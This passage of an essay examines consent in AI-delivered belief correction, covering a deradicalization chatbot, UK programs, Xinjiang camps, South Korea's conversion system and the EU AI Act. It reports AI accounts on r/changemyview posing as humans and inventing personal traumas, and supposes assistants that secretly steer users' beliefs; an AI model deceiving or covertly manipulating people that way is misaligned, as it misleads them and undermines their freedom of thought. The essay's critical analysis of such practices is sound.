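If regular conversations sustain a new belief, release would protect people less than it did in the 1950s. A chatbot on a released prisoner's phone could answer his relatives' objections as they came up. He could delete the chatbot unless the terms of his release forbade it.

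### A chatbot that feels like a friend

The closest real example of a corrector that stays in touch is Aldous, a chatbot that Mythos Labs offered to 52 former jihadists in Indonesia and the Philippines. By the company's own figures, 61% of them showed lower risk after three months.

Champion reports no control group, so we can't tell how many participants would have improved anyway. Human practitioners also worked with them, and 92% of these practitioners said the chatbot's risk assessments helped them give better advice. Some of the improvement could have come from the chatbot's conversations, the practitioners' better advice, or the passage of time.

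One user, a former Islamic State fighter, described writing to Aldous during breaks "as if he were my friend." Another liked that it answered immediately. No counselor could be on call whenever any of 52 people had an idle moment. That availability could be very valuable to someone who is lonely, newly out of prison and tempted to contact his old group late at night. According to Mythos Labs, Aldous steered users away from violent fantasies and toward constructive goals.

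The same availability could make people less guarded. Participants knew that the program's administrators would see everything they wrote, but someone resting and chatting with a friend may still reveal more than in an interview. If so, practitioners would get a more accurate picture of him, and he would have fewer settings in which to keep a belief to himself.

These comments are weak evidence of how people really felt, because Mythos Labs passed them on and its users had reasons to sound grateful. Officials have described the Xinjiang home stays in similar terms. In The New Arab's *Male Chinese officials sleep with Uighur hosts*, a Communist Party official in Kashgar claims that the visitors and families "develop feelings for one another," but the families were in no position to contradict him.

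Genuine affection would bring its own problem, because it could turn into dependence. Champion warns that the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit a computer program with human understanding and empathy, can lead to attachment, heavy use and even dependence. A person who depends on a chatbot is a captive audience even without a locked door or a court order, because closing the app would mean losing the company. There is no evidence yet that this happened with Aldous, but three months may be too short to see it.

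A shortage of staff also creates pressure to close cases, because a mentor with a full caseload has to move on to the next person, sometimes too early. Software doesn't create that pressure. Aldous could keep answering the same man for years at little cost, which might help him through a relapse or keep him under observation long after he had stopped being a danger. Someone would have to set an end date, and Mythos Labs is already planning to take Aldous to other regions.

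## At what point can a person refuse?

If a chatbot can keep talking to someone for years, the points at which he can refuse matter a good deal. A program may need his agreement when he enters it, at each session, when its aim changes, and when he wants to leave. Leaving is a point of consent because a program he is free to leave can continue only while he agrees to it.

A program can give people a chance to refuse at some of these points and not at others. A man might join to get help finding work, then discover that his mentor has begun to question his religion. He agreed to join, but nobody asked him whether he accepted the new aim.

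### Channel, the compulsory program and the camps

Channel is Britain's voluntary scheme for people at risk of radicalization. The government's *Channel duty guidance*, updated in October 2025, tells officials to get signed consent by the time support begins. The person must know why he is getting the support, what the program aims to do and what to expect, and he must agree without coercion. For a child, a parent or guardian must agree.

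But the person can refuse only the support, not the assessment, because the request for consent comes fairly late. Before anyone asks him, police collect information about him from bodies such as schools and health services, and a panel of local officials decides whether to take the case. The rules bar him from the panel's meetings. If the panel turns his case down, officials may never contact him directly.

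If he refuses or later withdraws, Channel closes his case. The panel can still reassess him, and if officials think he remains a terrorism risk, they refer him to the police. Someone who knows this may feel he has to accept. But the police would presumably watch a dangerous person even if Channel did not exist, so their involvement alone does not make his consent worthless. A fairer test is whether refusing leaves him worse off than if he had never been offered the program.

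The UK government requires fresh consent when a participant turns 18, but not when his case moves to a new area. Its rules also don't require a new signature when a panel revises his support plan, so the panel could add sessions with a specialist who challenges his ideology. He would still be free to withdraw.

The Desistance and Disengagement Programme gives some of its participants much less choice. It works with people who have been involved in terrorism, and its one-to-one sessions include theological and ideological mentoring. According to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2019), last updated in May 2026, people on probation risk going back to prison if they fail to engage. The government can also use civil orders to make people it suspects of terrorism attend sessions, and those who don't could be prosecuted. The program had 199 participants in 2025/26, up from 63 in 2017/18, though not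 all had to take part.

"Engage" is ambiguous here. A man who turns up every week and argues with his mentor has attended, but officials still have to decide whether he has engaged. If they treat open disagreement as a failure to engage, he has a strong reason to pretend to agree. A chatbot could make this worse, because it could score every reply, while a human mentor may let a sullen hour pass.

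Detainees in the Xinjiang camps had no chance to consent. The Chinese government has claimed that people agree to enter, but Zenz, who obtained more than 25,000 local government files, found no document supporting this, and none showing that detainees signed an agreement or could ask to leave. The 2017 order called for security measures to stop detainees from escaping during family visits. It also required three to six months of skills training after the minimum one-year stay, so detainees who met the standard for re-education still couldn't go home.

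### Arrests and signatures

Even a re-education program that ignored consent had to begin with an event that other people could dispute. When police took someone away, his family knew the date and could phone the police station, look for a lawyer or offer a bribe, as some Falun Gong families did. The detainee himself still had no right to refuse.

Some programs also needed a person's cooperation. South Korea's "ideology conversion system" offered political prisoners better treatment and a chance of parole if they renounced their supposed communism. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 878/1999* (2003) concerns Yong-Joo Kang, an opponent of the country's military government. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 1986, relying on confessions he said the security service had obtained by torture. He rejected the communist label, refused to "convert" and spent 13 years in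 solitary confinement.

Kang and 41 other prisoners challenged the conversion system in South Korea's Constitutional Court in 1992, but the court ruled that they had filed too late. Kang was released under an amnesty in 1999. In 2003, the UN Human Rights Committee found that South Korea had violated his rights and owed him compensation. By then the government had replaced the system with an oath to obey the law, which the committee also considered coercive.

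Because the state demanded that Kang convert, Kang knew what it wanted and had a definite way to withhold it. Falun Gong practitioners could also refuse whenever officials gave them a renunciation to sign. But the consequences of refusing were so severe that it is hard to call the demand a protection without heavy qualification. Some people protected their beliefs by signing instead, since an official who had a signature might stop asking questions.

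An AI program that estimates belief from months of conversation doesn't need a signed statement. This would spare people the punishment for refusing to sign, but they would also lose a clear moment to refuse and the chance to satisfy officials with a false statement.

Nothing equivalent to an arrest happens when a general assistant starts to steer its user. If the slant comes with a software update, the user can't name the day it began and would struggle to show a court that anything had happened to him.

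### A chatbot that flags its user

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to direct users to crisis support when the companies' systems flag them as at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. ThroughLine uses a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. In April, Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported that the startup was developing a similar tool for people who show violent extremist tendencies on ChatGPT. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services.

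The early version of the story said users "will be" directed to deradicalization support, while a later one, Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, said "could be". ThroughLine was testing the technology but had not set a release date or decided whether to alert authorities to dangerous users. The table below therefore shows how consent might work in a tool of this kind, not how ThroughLine's product works.

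| Step | Has the user agreed? |
|---|---|
| The platform scans conversations for signs of extremism | Implied at most, by accepting the terms of service |
| The software flags the user | No |
| The assistant suggests a support chatbot | Asked, if the user can decline and carry on as before |
| The support chatbot begins to challenge the user's beliefs | Asked only if it announces this aim first |
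| The company contacts the user again later | Asked only if the user gave permission for follow-up |
| The company alerts the authorities | No |
| The user closes the window | The conversation ends, but the flag and transcript may remain |

The change of aim would be easy to miss. Someone who accepts help because he is lonely and angry has not agreed to a debate about his politics, but a single friendly conversation could move from one to the other. Whether he can refuse also depends on what "directed" means in practice. He can ignore a suggested helpline, but if the assistant refused to help with anything else until he had talked to the support chatbot, he would lose the whole service by saying no.

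Asking first would also let people who were flagged by mistake decline. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, one in 10,000 of whom is drifting toward violent extremism. A detector that catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 users correctly and about 100,000 by mistake. More than nine in ten flagged users would be wrongly flagged people, such as novelists, students and worried parents.

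ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, has a good argument for offering flagged users help. He told Reuters that if an assistant shuts down the conversation when a person discloses a crisis, nobody knows that it happened and the person may still have no support. For many flagged users, an invitation to talk would be better than a ban or a visit from the police. But making that offer doesn't require hiding its purpose.

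### The experiment on r/changemyview

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 AI accounts there, which posted more than 1,500 comments (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). To tailor replies, the researchers used other AI models to infer users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, used an AI judge to choose one and published it after a random delay.

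The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it in late April. Reddit banned the accounts.

These users had agreed to persuasion more explicitly than most people do. They had asked others to change their minds, and they could ignore any reply or leave. But they had not agreed to take part in research, to let software profile them, or to argue with a machine posing as a person.

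Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, sometimes a personal trauma. The share was 67% when comments that referred to the other person's identity were included. Some users awarded the accounts "deltas", the forum's marker for a changed opinion. A reader who gave a comment extra weight because of an invented life story was relying on false evidence.

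### What freedom of thought covers

Under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments can limit what people say and do for reasons such as public safety, but they may never interfere with thought itself, even in an emergency.

Shaheed (2021), writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggests in *Freedom of thought* that the right to freedom of thought may include the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them, and not to have them altered by impermissible means. He also considers whether governments must create conditions in which people can think freely, but reports a warning that they could use such a duty to justify re-education.

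Coercion is the clearest impermissible means. The Human Rights Committee has applied the term to threats of violence or criminal penalties, and to restrictions on people's access to education, medical care or jobs. But the Covenant's drafters reasoned that coercion should not include "moral or intellectual persuasion". For cases in between, Shaheed suggests looking at several factors:

- **Consent.** Did the person agree, freely and with enough information?
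- **Concealment.** Would a reasonable person notice the attempt to influence him?
- **Power.** Does the influencer have more power than the person, and use it to promote one view and exclude others?
- **Harm.** Did the influence cause or intend harm? Some experts regard this as an aggravating factor, not a requirement.

The Xinjiang camps would fail every criterion, and a debunking dialogue with a volunteer would probably pass. An assistant that secretly steered people away from their religion would do badly on consent and concealment, even if its claims were true.

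Britain's compulsory program is harder to judge. Participants face the threat of recall to prison, which is a punishment, but the government could reply that it punishes people for missing sessions and not for what they believe. That defense would be much stronger if people could attend, remain unconvinced and suffer no penalty.

AI-delivered correction may also conflict with the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, because tailoring a rebuttal requires the person's own reasons. If officials forced the person to give those reasons, they might violate this freedom before the chatbot made any argument.

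Freedom of thought has had little practical force so far. Shaheed reports that courts have tended to decide such cases under other rights, and the only possible exception he finds in the Human Rights Committee's work is Kang's case. Even in that case, the committee emphasized that South Korea had discriminated against prisoners because of their political opinions, so a program that treated every ideology alike might be harder to challenge.

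The Covenant also binds only governments that have ratified it, not companies. China had signed but not ratified it when the Xinjiang camps opened. Shaheed urges technology companies to assess whether their products could violate freedom of thought, but his recommendations are not binding.

### What the EU's ban covers

The EU's AI Act does apply to companies. Since February 2025, *Article 5* has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make informed decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate.

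However, the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's explanatory text (*Recital 29*, on the European Commission's site) mentions in particular harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that deceives a patient into dropping a treatment or a believer into giving away her savings. Giving up a religion or a political cause is much less clearly a significant harm if the person remains healthy and solvent. Changing a person's beliefs but not their behavior may not meet the ban's behavior condition either.

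Under the Commission's guidelines, the harm threshold may allow some subliminal techniques. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, lists those that encourage people to stop smoking among the uses unlikely to cause significant harm. An operator that considered a belief dangerous would probably argue that removing it was just as beneficial. Regulators might disagree. The guidelines are not binding and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator.

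The invented life stories on Reddit were deceptive, but losing an argument about an ordinary opinion would rarely be a significant harm. A government program could also fall outside the ban because the Act's general exceptions, including the one for national security, apply to Article 5, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Britain, which runs both Channel and the compulsory program, is no longer in the EU.

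Under *Recital 29* of the Act, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as getting the patient's explicit consent. An operator that described belief correction as therapy would therefore have to meet the standards for therapy. But the ban doesn't require every persuasive chatbot to ask for consent.

### Does persuasion need consent?

Teachers, journalists and friends regularly change our minds without asking first, and we would know much less if they needed permission. A doctor who tells a patient that his herbal remedy doesn't work gives him useful information. If what she says is true, he has lost only a false belief, and he has no obvious right to have other people protect it.

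A consent rule would also favor whoever reached a person first. The recruiter who drew a teenager into a violent group didn't ask for consent, and it would be odd if only the people trying to draw him out had to get it. If correction required permission, many of those who refused would be the people who most needed it.

This objection is right about most persuasion, since disliking canvassers doesn't give us a right to silence them. People do dislike being persuaded. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. Participants considered outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy when it aimed to persuade rather than inform, and they judged it more harshly when an AI would do the talking. However, they were only imagining these conversations.

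Concealment is a better reason for limits. When a friend argues with us, we can ask what he has left out, consider his motives and change the subject. Someone whose assistant secretly steers him doesn't know there is an argument to answer. This is a problem even if every statement is true, because an operator can select only the facts that support one side. But concealment calls for disclosure more than for consent. If the operator reveals its aim and instructions, the person can argue back or leave, and it is unclear why he should also have to give formal consent. In one British experiment, this kind of disclosure halved the chatbot's effect.

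One-sided power doesn't by itself show that a person can't refuse. The operator has fixed the conclusion in advance and may know a great deal about the user, and the user can't change the operator's mind by out-arguing the chatbot. But a missionary has usually fixed the conclusion too, and a professor knows more than her students. Power matters more when the operator can reward or punish the user. A tenant may agree with a housing office's chatbot, whether or not it is accurate, because he fears for his application. Power also matters when an assistant is someone's main source of news, because the operator can keep opposing views from them.

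The case for requiring consent is strongest when a person cannot leave or stop listening, because it then holds even if the operator is open, honest and correct. We tolerate uninvited arguments largely because we can walk away from them. If a hospital made a patient listen every morning to a lecture on the historical errors in her scriptures, she would have good grounds to complain even if the lecture were accurate.

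Societies make some people listen without their consent, as when children have to go to school or courts send offenders to classes. The child's needs or the offender's conduct may justify making them attend, but not making them believe what they are taught. Under Article 18, no public interest can justify coercing thought.

An operator does not need permission to argue openly with someone who can leave without losing anything. It needs permission, or some other strong justification, when the person can't leave or would lose something important by refusing. But those are the situations where people find it hardest to agree freely.

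### What workable consent would require

An operator would have to ask for consent to belief correction separately from everything else. Accepting an assistant's terms of service is not enough, and someone who wants crisis support should be able to get it without an argument about their politics. Before deciding, the person would need to know which belief the operator wants to change, who will read the conversations and what will happen if they refuse.

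The chatbot that does the persuading should not be the one that asks people for consent. An AI that can raise more money than professional canvassers might also be good at getting people to enroll or talking them out of leaving. A fixed form or a person with no stake in the answer would be safer.

The person would also need to agree again whenever the aim changed, for example from keeping a man away from violence to changing his religious views. But renewed agreement has a weakness in belief correction, because the program may have changed the person's judgment. Someone the chatbot has persuaded will probably think it was right and agree to continue.

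As a partial remedy, he could say at the outset which changes in himself would worry him, and name a friend to watch for them. The operator could also end the sessions after a set period unless he restarts them. Asking for his consent before every conversation would probably help less, since people would soon agree without reading the question.

Leaving should be as easy as closing the window, and it should not count as evidence of extremism. The police could still act on anything that would have worried them without the program. If they treated refusal itself as suspicious, people would stay to look safe, and the operator would learn little from their agreement.

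People who decline also need a service as good as the one they turned down. The company behind a general assistant can easily provide this by offering the same model at the same price without the instructions to correct beliefs. A housing office could process applications just as fast for people who don't talk to its chatbot. Rewards for accepting can also be coercive. The UN Human Rights Committee considered South Korea's system coercive partly because prisoners who converted could get better treatment and a better chance of parole.

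Rehabilitation is a harder case, since a program may turn to a chatbot because it is short of counselors. A man who can talk to a chatbot tonight or a counselor in four months may choose the chatbot without really wanting it. People could turn Aldous down, but how free they were to do so depends on what help they would have got instead. Hiring enough counselors would use up some of the money the software was meant to save.

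A compulsory program can't meet all of these conditions, and its managers shouldn't describe attendance as consent. Managers could still let participants choose a human over a chatbot, keep their reasons to themselves and disagree without penalty. Britain's program had 199 participants in its latest year, few enough to keep a human mentor available to each of them.
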